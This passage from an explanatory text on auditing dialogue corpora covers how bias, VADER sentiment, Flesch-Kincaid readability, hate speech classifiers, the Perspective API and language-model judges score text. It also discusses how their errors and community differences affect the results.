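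Averaging many ratings gives a steadier number but does not remove the disagreement among raters. Ratings of the sentence about the president's unwillingness had a standard deviation of 1.21 on a scale only three points long. The average of 1.90 does not show this wide disagreement, and neither does the output of a model trained to predict averages.

Suresh and colleagues argue that "biased or not" is a poorly defined question because people have different thresholds for bias, and those thresholds vary with the subject. They trained their model to judge which of two versions of a Wikipedia article is more biased, a question on which earlier studies had found more agreement. Applied to other kinds of text, the model ranked laws as the least biased and news as the most, with Wikipedia in between. This is encouraging for audits, which often need only to compare one corpus with another. But the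 model learned by comparing versions of the same article, whereas two dialogue corpora usually differ in subject as well as slant. Global Voices' *Using Bias Prism in NewsFrames* (2018), a guide to another experimental tool for scoring sentences, also warns that the tool is not meant to sort statements into biased and unbiased.

### Calculating a sentiment score

The second program, VADER, estimates the feeling in a text from a list of words. To build the list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected over 9,000 words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms. Ten people rated each one from -4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). The researchers kept the terms whose average was not zero and on which the raters did not differ too widely, which left just over 7,500. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9 and "great" 3.1, while "horrible" scores -2.5 and a frowning emoticon -2.2. The researchers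 asked the raters to choose the value most other people would choose, because in pilot tests this brought the ratings closer together. The ratings therefore reflect what people believe to be the common view of a word, and may understate how much their own views differ.

VADER looks up a value for each word in a text and adjusts it with a few rules. The constants below come from *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues.

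- An intensifier such as "very" directly before a word moves its value 0.293 further from zero, and a softener such as "slightly" moves it the same distance back.
- Capital letters add 0.733 to the strength of a listed word if other words in the text are not in capitals.
- A negation among the three words before a listed word multiplies its value by -0.74.
- "But" halves the values of the words before it and increases those after it by half.
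- Each exclamation mark, up to four, adds 0.292 to the strength of the total.

The program adds up the adjusted values to get a total $x$, then squeezes the total into the range from -1 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+15}}$$

| Text | Total $x$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1.9 | 0.44 |
| very good | 1.9 + 0.293 = 2.193 | 0.49 |
| that is GOOD | 1.9 + 0.733 = 2.633 | 0.56 |
| not good | 1.9 × -0.74 = -1.406 | -0.34 |
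| not very good | 2.193 × -0.74 = -1.623 | -0.39 |
| great but horrible | 3.1 × 0.5 - 2.5 × 1.5 = -2.2 | -0.49 |

The multiplier for negation is smaller than 1 because "not good" is usually weaker as criticism than "good" is as praise. Combining the rules can still give odd results, such as scoring "not very good" as more negative than "not good", although many speakers use the first phrase as the milder criticism.

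Long posts also tend to score near the ends of the scale. Five words as mild as "okay" add up to 4.5 and score 0.76, whereas a single "great" scores 0.62. Scoring whole posts will therefore give different results from scoring sentences and averaging them. An average near zero could come from a corpus of bland remarks or from one in which affection and abuse cancel out.

In VADER, a word that is not on the list contributes 0, so a hostile sentence made only of unlisted words scores 0, the same as a neutral remark. "Go back where you came from" is a likely example, since its words are all everyday ones that express no feeling on their own.

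The opposite error occurs when a listed word has a technical meaning. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tested VADER on 480 short texts, some emotional and some neutral, that avoided naming any emotion. VADER separated many of the emotional texts from the neutral ones, but it did so by picking up words for events, such as "death" and "withdrawal", and its scores did not follow the emotions the texts conveyed. It also registered sentiment in neutral texts with vivid technical vocabulary, because of words such as "error" and "block". These words are common in technical support conversations, so a corpus of them could score as negative even if the users are cheerful.

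### How accurate VADER is

Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER on 4,200 tweets, each rated by 20 people. Its scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.881, about the same as an individual rater's (0.888). When the researchers sorted the tweets into positive, neutral and negative, VADER had an F1 score of 0.96 and individual raters 0.84. F1 is high only if a method finds most of the texts in a class and seldom puts others there by mistake.

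A program can beat individual people in such a test because the correct answer is the group's average, and each person's answers differ from it. The test also favored VADER because the researchers had worked out its rules from tweets and written 200 of the test tweets themselves to try out effects such as capitals and exclamation marks.

VADER has done much worse on longer and more complicated posts. In *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, Li, Karampatakis and colleagues (2025) had five experts label 400 posts from two forums for people with lung conditions. Language models matched the experts' majority label 81% to 89% of the time, while older methods, including VADER, matched it 48% to 72% of the time. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, with agreement of 0.59 on one forum and 0.52 on the other. When the researchers counted VADER as a sixth expert,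 agreement fell to 0.41 and 0.45. Counting a language model instead raised it slightly.

The comparison favored the language models because they received the experts' written rules for difficult cases, which VADER cannot use. Being able to tell a model what to look for is also a real advantage for researchers. A forum post in which a patient thanks the group, worries about an operation and complains about a hospital is hard to reduce to one label by adding up the scores of its words.

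Researchers still use VADER, partly because it is fast. Hutto and Gilbert reported that it scored a corpus in a fraction of a second, while more complex methods of the time could take hours. Anyone can also read its word list and rules to see why a sentence got its score. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) applied it to English posts from a social network whose only users are AI agents.

VADER users disagree on what score counts as positive. That paper counts any score of at least 0.05, as Hutto and Gilbert did, while Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares people's sentences with those of language models, requires a score above 0.5. The word "good" scores 0.44, so it is positive under the first two rules and neutral under the third. The shares of positive sentences given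 in two reports therefore cannot be compared without checking which threshold each used.

The tool's mistakes may also depend on who is writing. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) tested VADER and other tools. If the finding in the title holds for VADER, a mostly male forum could appear less emotional than a mixed one only because VADER misses more of the emotion its members express.

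### Calculating a readability grade

The third program in the audit computes the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, an estimate of the US school grade a person needs to have reached to read a text. J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues fitted the formula in 1975 to how well US Navy personnel understood passages from training manuals. It needs only three counts:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

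"I don't know" has three one-syllable words. Its grade is 0.39 × 3 + 11.8 × 1 - 15.59 = -2.62, which matches no school grade and means the sentence is very easy to read. "The committee postponed the legislation" has five words and 11 syllables, or 2.2 syllables per word, so its grade is 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × 2.2 - 15.59 = 12.32, the end of high school. Both sentences are short, so nearly all of the difference in grade comes from the number of syllables per word.

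The formula works best on passages long enough for the averages to be stable. In conversation, a whole turn may be one word. "Yes" gets a grade of -3.40, and "Absolutely", with four syllables, gets 32. A corpus of short replies can therefore contain extreme individual grades even if every reply is easy to read.

Missing punctuation distorts the grade further, because the program uses punctuation to find where sentences end. Suppose a chat log contains ten replies of "I don't know". With a full stop after each one, the grade for the whole log is -2.62. If the users left out the full stops and the program treats the log as one sentence of 30 words, the grade rises to 7.91, although the log is no harder to understand. Treating each message as a sentence would avoid this error, but some people split one sentence across several messages and others put several sentences in one message.

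The averaging method affects the grade even for well-punctuated text. The average of the grades for "I don't know" and the sentence about the committee is 4.85. Scoring them as one text of eight words and 14 syllables gives 6.62. An audit that reports a readability grade should state how it divided the text into sentences and how it combined them. Otherwise, a difference of a grade or two between corpora may come from the calculation.

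### What sentiment and readability reveal about risk

Sentiment has no fixed relation to harm. People in a bereavement support group write sad messages that do no harm, and a doctor may have to give bad news. A scammer's messages are usually warm. If a user describes a dangerous diet and a chatbot replies "Great plan!", the reply gets a clearly positive sentiment score.

Abuse often contains negative words, so a low sentiment score can help a researcher find passages to check. The researcher would still have to read them, because an insult, a complaint about an insult and a film plot could all get the same score. VADER's score is also one of the 14 features in the bias model, so high scores on both bias and sentiment are not independent evidence of a problem.

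Sentiment is also a poor substitute for the bias score. In Hutto's test on real news, the strength of a sentence's sentiment explained only 9.9% of the variance in how biased people found it, compared with 24.5% for the full set of features.

Readability is more useful for assessing the risk that users will misunderstand a chatbot. If a chatbot explains a prescription in language that a patient cannot follow, the patient may take the wrong dose, and people with less schooling or a different first language are more likely to be affected. The reading grade of the chatbot's replies matters more here than that of the training corpus, and asking patients what they understood would be a better test than counting syllables.

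A readability grade is little help in detecting prejudice. Hutto had expected harder sentences to affect how credible a writer seemed, but in the test on real news, the grade had no significant correlation with perceived bias. Insults tend to be short. For example, "Go back where you came from" has six one-syllable words and a grade of -1.45. If it also scores 0 for sentiment, an auditor using only these two numbers would take it for an easy, neutral sentence.

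Sentiment and readability scores therefore mainly describe a corpus. They can show that two sets of conversations differ in tone and style, which can help a developer choose how a system will sound. Developers need other evidence to determine whether that difference makes one set more dangerous to train on.

### Rating chatbots for trust

Srivastava, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Chatbot Trustworthiness Ratings*, tried to turn automatic scores into ratings that ordinary users could act on and that an outsider could produce without seeing a chatbot's training data. Their system checks biased wording, abusive language, leaks of private information and conversational complexity. It uses Hutto's model to detect bias and adapts the 2017 test with planted secrets to detect leaks. It measures complexity by specialized vocabulary and dialogue structure instead of Flesch-Kincaid, and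 does not use VADER as a separate check.

Each of the four checks produces a risk level of low, medium or high, and the system combines the results according to what a user cares about. In one example, the most important issue has a weight of 3, the next 2, then 1 and 0. The risk level with the highest total weight becomes the overall rating, and a tie goes to the worse level. With these weights, leaking private information would not affect a chatbot's overall rating for a user who ranked privacy last.

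The researchers defined four types of user, such as those most concerned about privacy or fairness, and asked 51 people whether the order of priorities for each type seemed right. More than half agreed with each one. This supports the idea that users have different priorities, but the survey did not test whether chatbots with better ratings deserved more trust.

For the main trial, the researchers used four collections of dialogues as stand-ins for chatbots: technical support for the operating system Ubuntu, insurance questions, a company's human resources bot and restaurant bookings. All four were rated low risk for bias and abuse, but the individual scores are less reassuring. "Mint seems better", a mild opinion about a rival to Ubuntu, received the maximum bias score of 1 after the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. So did a customer's question about which company had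 the best retirement plan. The abuse check gave 0.5 to a polite request in which someone had typed "hoe" for "how".

These errors matter more in a rating than in a research audit. A researcher can read the highest-scoring sentences and see that the program scored a preference as prejudice, but a user who sees only "low" or "high" can't detect the error. Combining four checks does not correct a mistake in one of them.

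The leakage scale also appears to be reversed. The researchers could not run the leakage test on the Ubuntu chats, which can involve several people, so they assigned that collection a medium score of 0.5. For each of the other three collections, they trained a model on the data with ten planted secrets and recorded how many passes through the data it needed to reproduce more than half of them. A collection scored 0, the lowest risk, if its model did so within 15 passes, and 1 if its model needed more than 30. But a model that reproduces secrets after less training is presumably more dangerous. Reversing the scale would change the insurance collection from low to high risk for leaks, and the human resources and restaurant collections from high to low. Since the ratings for privacy-minded users depend most on this test, those users may choose the wrong chatbot if they rely on the published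 ratings.

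## Scoring a corpus for hate speech and offensive language

Hate speech attacks or demeans people for their religion, nationality or other group membership, while offensive language is rude or abusive without targeting people for belonging to a group. A word list cannot separate the two, because people use the same slurs and swear words to threaten a stranger, quote a song or greet a friend. Henderson and colleagues therefore based their 2017 audit on a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort texts into classes. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) had introduced this classifier to distinguish hateful tweets from merely offensive ones.

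### Training the classifier

Davidson and colleagues started with the website Hatebase's list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms and collected 85.4 million tweets from the timelines of the 33,458 users they found. They then drew a random sample of about 25,000 of these tweets, each containing at least one term on the list.

Crowd workers, paid online for small tasks, labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The researchers gave them a definition of hate speech and told them to consider the context, since a word does not by itself make a tweet hateful. At least three workers labeled each tweet, and the majority decided. Of the 24,802 tweets on which a majority agreed, about 5% were hate speech, 76% were offensive and 17% were neither. A program that flagged every tweet containing a listed term as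 hate speech would therefore have been wrong roughly 19 times in 20.

The next step turned each tweet into numbers. Most represent single words, pairs and triples of words, and a word has more weight if few other tweets contain it. Others represent sequences of parts of speech, the tweet's length, and its hashtags, links and mentions of other users. The researchers also included a VADER sentiment score and a modified Flesch-Kincaid grade, so the audit's figures for hate speech are not fully independent of its scores for sentiment and readability.

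The classifier itself is a logistic regression. Like the bias model, it adds up weighted features, but it then converts the total $z$ into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Davidson and colleagues trained one such model for each class to separate it from the other two, and assigned each tweet to the class with the highest probability. If a tweet scores 0.40 for hate speech and 0.55 for offensive language, it counts as offensive, and the 0.40 does not affect the hate speech count.

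### Accuracy on hate speech

Precision is the share of texts assigned to a class that belong in it, and recall is the share of texts in the class that the classifier finds. Averaged over all the tweets, the classifier had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.90. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall was 0.61. The overall figures are high mainly because most of the tweets were offensive. A classifier that labeled every tweet offensive would be right about 76% of the time and find no hate speech.

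The low precision follows from the same imbalance. The classifier wrongly labeled only about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the harmless ones as hate speech. But a typical sample of 1,000 tweets from this corpus includes about 50 hateful, 760 offensive and 170 harmless ones. The classifier would flag about 30 of the hateful tweets, 38 of the offensive ones and three of the harmless ones as hate speech, so most of its flags would be mistakes.

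Even these results may be too favorable. Davidson and colleagues compared candidate models on held-out tweets, but they trained the final model on the entire dataset and then used it to label the same tweets. If the published scores come from those labels, they measure performance on tweets the classifier was trained on.

The classifier misses some hateful tweets that contain no slur or swear word, such as one saying that people who are not Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to be alive in the United States. For the same reason, it would probably miss "Go back where you came from", which VADER also misses. It is also weaker on less common targets. It did well on anti-Black racism and homophobia, but missed a tweet demanding the deportation of Chinese people, even though the tweet included a slur.

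The third kind is hatred of women, where the problem starts with the labels. The crowd workers tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, and the classifier learned to do the same. A forum full of contempt for women could therefore score low for hate speech and high for offensive language. More tweets labeled the same way would not correct this. The workers also made plain mistakes, such as labeling a complaint about a sports team's racist name as hate speech.

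### Counting something rare

An audit can give the right total even if some labels are wrong, because errors in the two directions can cancel out, but they seldom do so when the class is rare. Suppose that a share $p$ of the sentences in a corpus is really offensive. The classifier flags a share $s$ of these (its recall) and a share $f$ of all the other sentences (its false-positive rate). The total share that it flags is

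$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the audit by Henderson and colleagues, the classifier flagged 0.13% of the Ubuntu technical support corpus as offensive. Suppose its recall there was 0.9 and it wrongly flagged one inoffensive sentence in a thousand. The true share would then be (0.0013 - 0.001) / (0.9 - 0.001), or about 0.033%, a quarter of the flagged share. In a million sentences, about 330 would be offensive. The classifier would correctly flag about 300 of those and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

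Nobody has measured the false-positive rate on these chats, and the estimate depends heavily on it:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.144% |
| 0.05% | 0.089% |
| 0.10% | 0.033% |
| 0.12% | 0.011% |
| 0.13% | 0% |

Recall matters less. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, raises the estimate only from 0.033% to 0.050%.

The missing rate can't be taken from Davidson and colleagues' own test. Their rate for harmless tweets was 2%, but the classifier flagged only 0.63% of the audit's Twitter corpus as hate speech, so the formula would give a negative share. The 2% is probably too high for ordinary tweets because every tweet in the test, including the harmless ones, contained a term from the Hatebase list. Most ordinary tweets don't, so a classifier that relies on such words is less likely to flag them. In technical support chats,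 phrases such as "killing a process" could also cause false flags.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, conclude that it is never safe to estimate how common something is with a classifier trained on other data unless people label some of the new texts. A random sample would be little use for the Ubuntu corpus, because people would have to label about 3,000 sentences, on average, to find one offensive one. Wu and Resnick recommend using the classifier's scores to choose the sample, with extra texts from the rare high-scoring range. The researcher then weights the results by how common each score is in the whole corpus. This works well for flagged sentences, but offensive sentences that the classifier missed remain hard to find, because in the example above only about one unflagged sentence in 30,000 would be offensive.

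A correction made for one corpus may also fail on the next. Wu and Resnick simulated a move from a dataset with 20% of its texts in the class of interest to one with 60%, and applied a correction based on a wrong assumption about what had stayed the same. With a strong classifier, the estimate of the class's share in the second dataset was 53%, which is tolerable, but with a weak one it was 24%.

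*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) measured how much worse detectors perform when hate speech is as rare as it is in practice. The researchers took random samples from all the tweets posted on September 21, 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three people labeled each of the 240,000 tweets. On average, 0.7% were hateful. They scored each detector by average precision, which is high when the detector ranks hateful tweets above the rest. The mean was 87.2% on sentences written to test detectors, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets, where a random ranking would score only about 0.7%. Merely offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 that the best detectors ranked as most hateful. The detectors did find a real signal, but their output would need checking before anyone could safely use it to remove posts or count hate speech.

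### What the Perspective API measures

For most of the past decade, researchers scored text for abuse with the Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. A program sends it a short text and receives a score from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the discussion. Separate scores cover insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and other attributes.

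Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but a comment can meet one condition without the other. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) cite a field experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on social media. The instructions for the people who labeled Perspective's training data also differed from the definition, allowing them to label a comment toxic if it met either condition.

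The service scores each text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before, so the same words get the same score whether friends are joking or a stranger is making threats.

The score is also not a rate, because the share of comments with a given score that are toxic depends on how common toxic comments are in the corpus. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. If 80% of the comments with a score of 0.8 in that set were toxic, the odds that such a comment was toxic were 4 to 1. In a corpus where only 1% of comments are toxic, and the scores otherwise behave in the same way, the odds fall to 4 to 99, so only about 4% of the comments with that score would be toxic. The score expresses how likely a comment is to be toxic, not how severe it is, so 0.8 does not mean that a comment is twice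 as harmful as one with 0.4.

Wu and Resnick paid crowd workers to label about 3,500 comments on news stories from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, using Perspective's definition of toxicity. Of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.5, workers labeled fewer than half as toxic, and adding up the raw scores greatly overstated toxicity on all three platforms. After correcting the scores, the researchers estimated that 7.75% of comments on Reddit, 9.39% on Twitter and 12.93% on YouTube were toxic in 2022. Toward the end of the year, one correction method ranked Twitter as more toxic than Reddit, and another ranked it as less toxic.

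### The review of 241 papers

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 compared it with other systems, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 61 used it to judge language models' output. The other 18 were critiques. In the 140 papers that used Perspective to measure, filter or judge text, its errors carry over into the findings or into the model trained on the filtered text.

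Many researchers used Perspective's toxicity score to measure something else. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gervais, Dye and Chin, who compared the scores of tweets from members of Congress with hand labels for political incivility. Their best F1 at any cutoff was 0.33. This result undermines studies that treat toxicity and political incivility as the same. It is weak evidence that Perspective fails to detect rudeness, since Perspective was not built to detect incivility as political scientists define it.

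Jigsaw also retrained Perspective while researchers were using it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them with abuse. Between the collection's release in 2020 and February 2023, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues give the net fall as 49%, but their counts of 21,744 toxic prompts before and 11,676 after work out to 46%.

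The change also affected comparisons between models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the existing output of 37 language models on a public leaderboard, one model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The retraining may still have improved the tool. Wu and Resnick noticed a sharp drop in Perspective's scores in May 2022, which brought the scores closer to their crowd workers' labels, though they were still too high. A researcher who compared scores from before and after the drop would have mistaken this improvement for a change in how people talked.

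### The case for Perspective, and its closure

Researchers had good reasons to choose Perspective, which was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. It also did comparatively well on the random tweets collected by Tonneau and colleagues, where it beat the best openly available hate speech detector in every language except German. Its average precision was 37.7% against 16% in French, but only 10.1% against 9% in English. In Nigeria, however, a local model scored 30.9% against Perspective's 8.6%.

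It has done worse in other tests. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained an open detector that outperformed it on a standard set of news comments. The ranking therefore depends on the texts, and a developer cannot assume that the best detector for tweets will also be the best for film scripts.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their critique may be one-sided. Jigsaw published documentation, training data and some of its own tests for bias, so outsiders could find and describe Perspective's faults. Its commercial competitors revealed less, so fewer complaints about them do not show that they are better.

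Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will operate until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. It cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone service. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat a published Perspective measurement or score a new text in the same way.

To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release identifies the texts but doesn't include them, so users have to get them from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. Researchers can run a new detector on the texts they can still get and compare its scores with Perspective's. This would help connect old findings with new ones, but it would not show which scores were right.

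### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is toxic. Unlike Perspective, it can take a definition, a rating scale and earlier turns of the conversation as input. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used this method to measure severity. Ratings from the small model GPT-4.1-nano correlated at 0.77 with human ratings, and ratings from a still cheaper Gemma model correlated at 0.72. In *Optimus* (2025), classifiers built from a version of Llama 2 had an average F1 of 90.3%, compared with 70% for Perspective and 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service.

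Results are worse on subtler abuse. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language models had trouble with nuanced hate speech and implicit racial or gender bias, and that performance varied widely between models. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models often disagree markedly about the same text. An auditor who changes the judge model may therefore measure a different rate of hate speech in the same corpus.

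The wording of the request can also affect the labels. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) had four models label tweets while playing characters with 16 personality types, and the labels varied with the character. For nearly all the models, the rate of disagreement with the crowd workers on Davidson and colleagues' tweets often exceeded 70%. Under the original three classes, a program that always answered "offensive" would disagree only about 24% of the time. Such high rates suggest that the models drew the line between hateful and offensive differently from the workers, more than that they misunderstood the tweets.

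More ordinary choices, such as task design and prompt wording, may also affect the labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5.4, labeled 3,000 of the same tweets under 12 task designs. The designs differed in whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also reported its confidence. As the title indicates, the labels were reliable but sensitive to the design. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla and measured how much their answers changed with the wording of the prompt.

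Switching to a language model does not necessarily prevent unannounced updates, because companies also update the models they host. *TriEval* (2026), a set of tests for language models, uses a model as its judge because Perspective could change between versions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name can change. A researcher can avoid this by downloading a model, keeping that exact version and publishing the prompt with the results.

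Consistent systems can still disagree with people. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed, meaning that members use them among themselves with pride or affection. At least five members of the relevant community labeled each post. The models that explained their decisions gave nearly the same explanation each time, yet agreement between the systems and the community's majority label ranged from -0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, and one system, WildGuard, flagged all of these as harmful.

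The test put the systems at a disadvantage in some ways. Its general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, are well behind the best models of late 2026. WildGuard was designed to judge requests to a chatbot, so the researchers had to convert its outputs to the test's categories. The human raters were also told to assume that the author belonged to the group. If the models did not receive the same instruction, some of their disagreement with the raters may come from that difference.

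Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts, which helped some models and made others worse. For ShieldGemma, which scores text against a written policy, they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F1 for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the gain to lower scores for all posts, which would also let more real abuse through. However, the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and only 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the statement may have helped the model distinguish them slightly better.

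Even a more accurate judge can overestimate hate speech when it is rare. Suppose a language model catches 95% of hate speech and wrongly flags 1% of other posts, in a corpus where 0.7% of posts are hateful, the average that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter. Of every 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag about 67 and wrongly flag about 99. The flagged share would be 1.7%, more than twice the true one. To correct this estimate, the auditor would need people to label a sample from that corpus, and a new sample whenever the model or prompt changed.

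## How the source community changes the scores

The four corpora in the 2017 audit come from very different groups of people. The Twitter corpus contains public exchanges between ordinary users, which Ritter, Cherry and Dolan gathered in 2009 by following replies from post to post. The Reddit Politics corpus contains comments by people who chose to discuss politics. The Cornell corpus contains dialogue between film characters, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee extracted from the scripts of 617 films, so its source community is screenwriters. The Ubuntu corpus comes from public chat channels where volunteers help users of the operating system. Many people type there at once, so Lowe and colleagues picked out the two-person conversations, mainly by looking for messages that began with another user's name.

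Henderson and colleagues ran the same tools on all four. The figures after ± are standard deviations, which show how far a text's score typically is from the average.

| Corpus | Bias (0 to 3) | Sentiment (-1 to 1) | Reading grade | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.155 ± 0.380 | 0.400 ± 0.597 | 3.2 ± 3.4 | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Reddit Politics | 0.146 ± 0.38 | -0.178 ± 0.69 | 6.3 ± 2.3 | 2.38% | 4.50% |
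| Cornell films | 0.162 ± 0.486 | 0.087 ± 0.551 | 2.0 ± 2.5 | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Ubuntu support | 0.068 ± 0.323 | 0.291 ± 0.582 | 6.1 ± 4.0 | 0.01% | 0.13% |

### How large the differences are

Judging by the counts behind the percentages, the tools scored about 305,000 texts from films, 3.6 million from Ubuntu, 4.9 million from Twitter and 20 million from Reddit. With so many texts, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The average bias scores for Twitter and Reddit Politics differ by 0.009. If the texts are independent, that is more than 40 times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is about 2% of a standard deviation, far too small to matter to a developer choosing between the two.

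Even the widest gap in bias, between films and Ubuntu, is less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Oddly, people arguing about politics score slightly below screenwriters and Twitter users. Hutto's model was fitted to news stories and may not detect slant in a comment thread, so the corpora could differ in slant by much more than their scores do.

Twitter and Reddit Politics differ much more clearly in sentiment, where their averages are 0.58 apart, or about 0.9 standard deviations. The largest gap in the table is in reading grade, where Reddit Politics is 4.2 grades above the films, or about 1.8 standard deviations.

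The classifier flagged hate speech nearly four times as often in Reddit Politics as on Twitter, but offensive language only about 1.2 times as often. Text length may explain part of these differences. Each text was probably one speaker's whole turn, since the number of film texts matches the number of lines of dialogue in the Cornell corpus. Tweets could have at most 140 characters when Ritter's group collected the Twitter corpus, while a Reddit comment can run to several paragraphs and so has more chances to include a word that triggers the classifier. If 2% of sentences contain such a word, the classifier would flag 2% of one-sentence turns but nearly 8% of four-sentence turns. Length should raise both rates, though, so it does not explain why the gap is much wider for hate speech.

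### Worse talk or a charged topic

A community can get a high score because its members say worse things, because their subject involves charged words, or because the tool misclassifies the way they talk. All three are plausible for Reddit Politics. Words such as "war" lower a VADER score whether the writer is gloating or grieving. The hate speech classifier is also sensitive to subject matter. Davidson and colleagues found that the harmless tweets it misclassified tended to mention race, sexuality and other categories that hateful users target. One such tweet praised the casting of an openly gay actor in a major film. People who discuss politics mention these categories often, so they could get a high hate speech rate without expressing any hatred.

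Comparing communities that discuss the same subject makes it easier to tell these explanations apart. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 subreddits (Reddit communities) that discuss AI. Twenty-one exist to support, oppose or debate it, and four, including r/ChatGPT, are for general discussion. A language model classified about 336,000 posts and labeled 30.0% of those in the first group toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general subreddits.

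The researchers first checked the model on 766 posts that they had labeled by hand. It found 79% of the toxic posts, and 73% of the posts it called toxic were toxic. Errors of that size are unlikely to produce a gap of nearly seven to one. The researchers also instructed the model not to count criticism of AI companies as toxic unless it was rude or insulting, so strong opinions alone should not have raised the rate. The most likely explanation is that people in the partisan subreddits are ruder.

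Rudeness seems to depend more on the community than on the news. When a new image generator caused a controversy in March 2025, the number of partisan posts rose by 141%, but the share of them that were toxic stayed between 28% and 32% from February to April. Toxicity rates varied widely even between subreddits on the same side of the debate, so a developer cannot assume that one anti-AI forum is about as toxic as another.

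The targets of toxic posts also differ between communities. In pro-AI subreddits, 67.2% of toxic posts attack people who oppose AI. In r/clankers, named after a derogatory term for robots, 84.1% attack AI systems. Developers might reasonably worry less about insults to robots than about insults to people, but a toxicity rate counts both equally.

Moderation also affects the scores. Zhang and colleagues excluded posts marked as removed or deleted in Reddit's records. In a strictly moderated subreddit, moderators remove the worst posts before anyone can score them, so a low rate may reflect moderation more than how members behave.

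A community can have low toxicity scores and still be harmful. *Is it a Qoincidence?* (2020) examines Voat, a lightly moderated alternative to Reddit, and its forum for QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers in power. The Perspective API gave 23.3% of posts on the QAnon forum a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 39.9% on Voat's general forums, so a developer choosing between them by toxicity would have selected the QAnon posts.

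### When the tool misreads a community

Technical support staff routinely advise users to "kill a process", which means to stop a running program. The classifier treated the phrase as hate speech, so Henderson and colleagues filtered out such references before counting. This left 503 flagged texts in the Ubuntu corpus, about one in 7,000. Their table gives only this corrected count.

The mistake was easy to notice because nobody expects much hate speech in a support channel. In Reddit Politics, a similar mistake would have produced a believable number, and the researchers would have had less reason to check it. Correcting only the surprising results also makes the corpora harder to compare, since the unsurprising results keep their errors.

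Such mistakes are likely because the bias model was trained on news and the hate speech classifier on tweets, not on support chats, film dialogue or long political comments. Only the Twitter corpus resembles either tool's training data, and even there the classifier makes more mistakes with some groups of users than with others.

### African American English

African American English is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, used by many but not all African Americans and by some other people. Detectors often mistake its informal vocabulary for abuse. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which means "I saw him yesterday" in this dialect. Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%.

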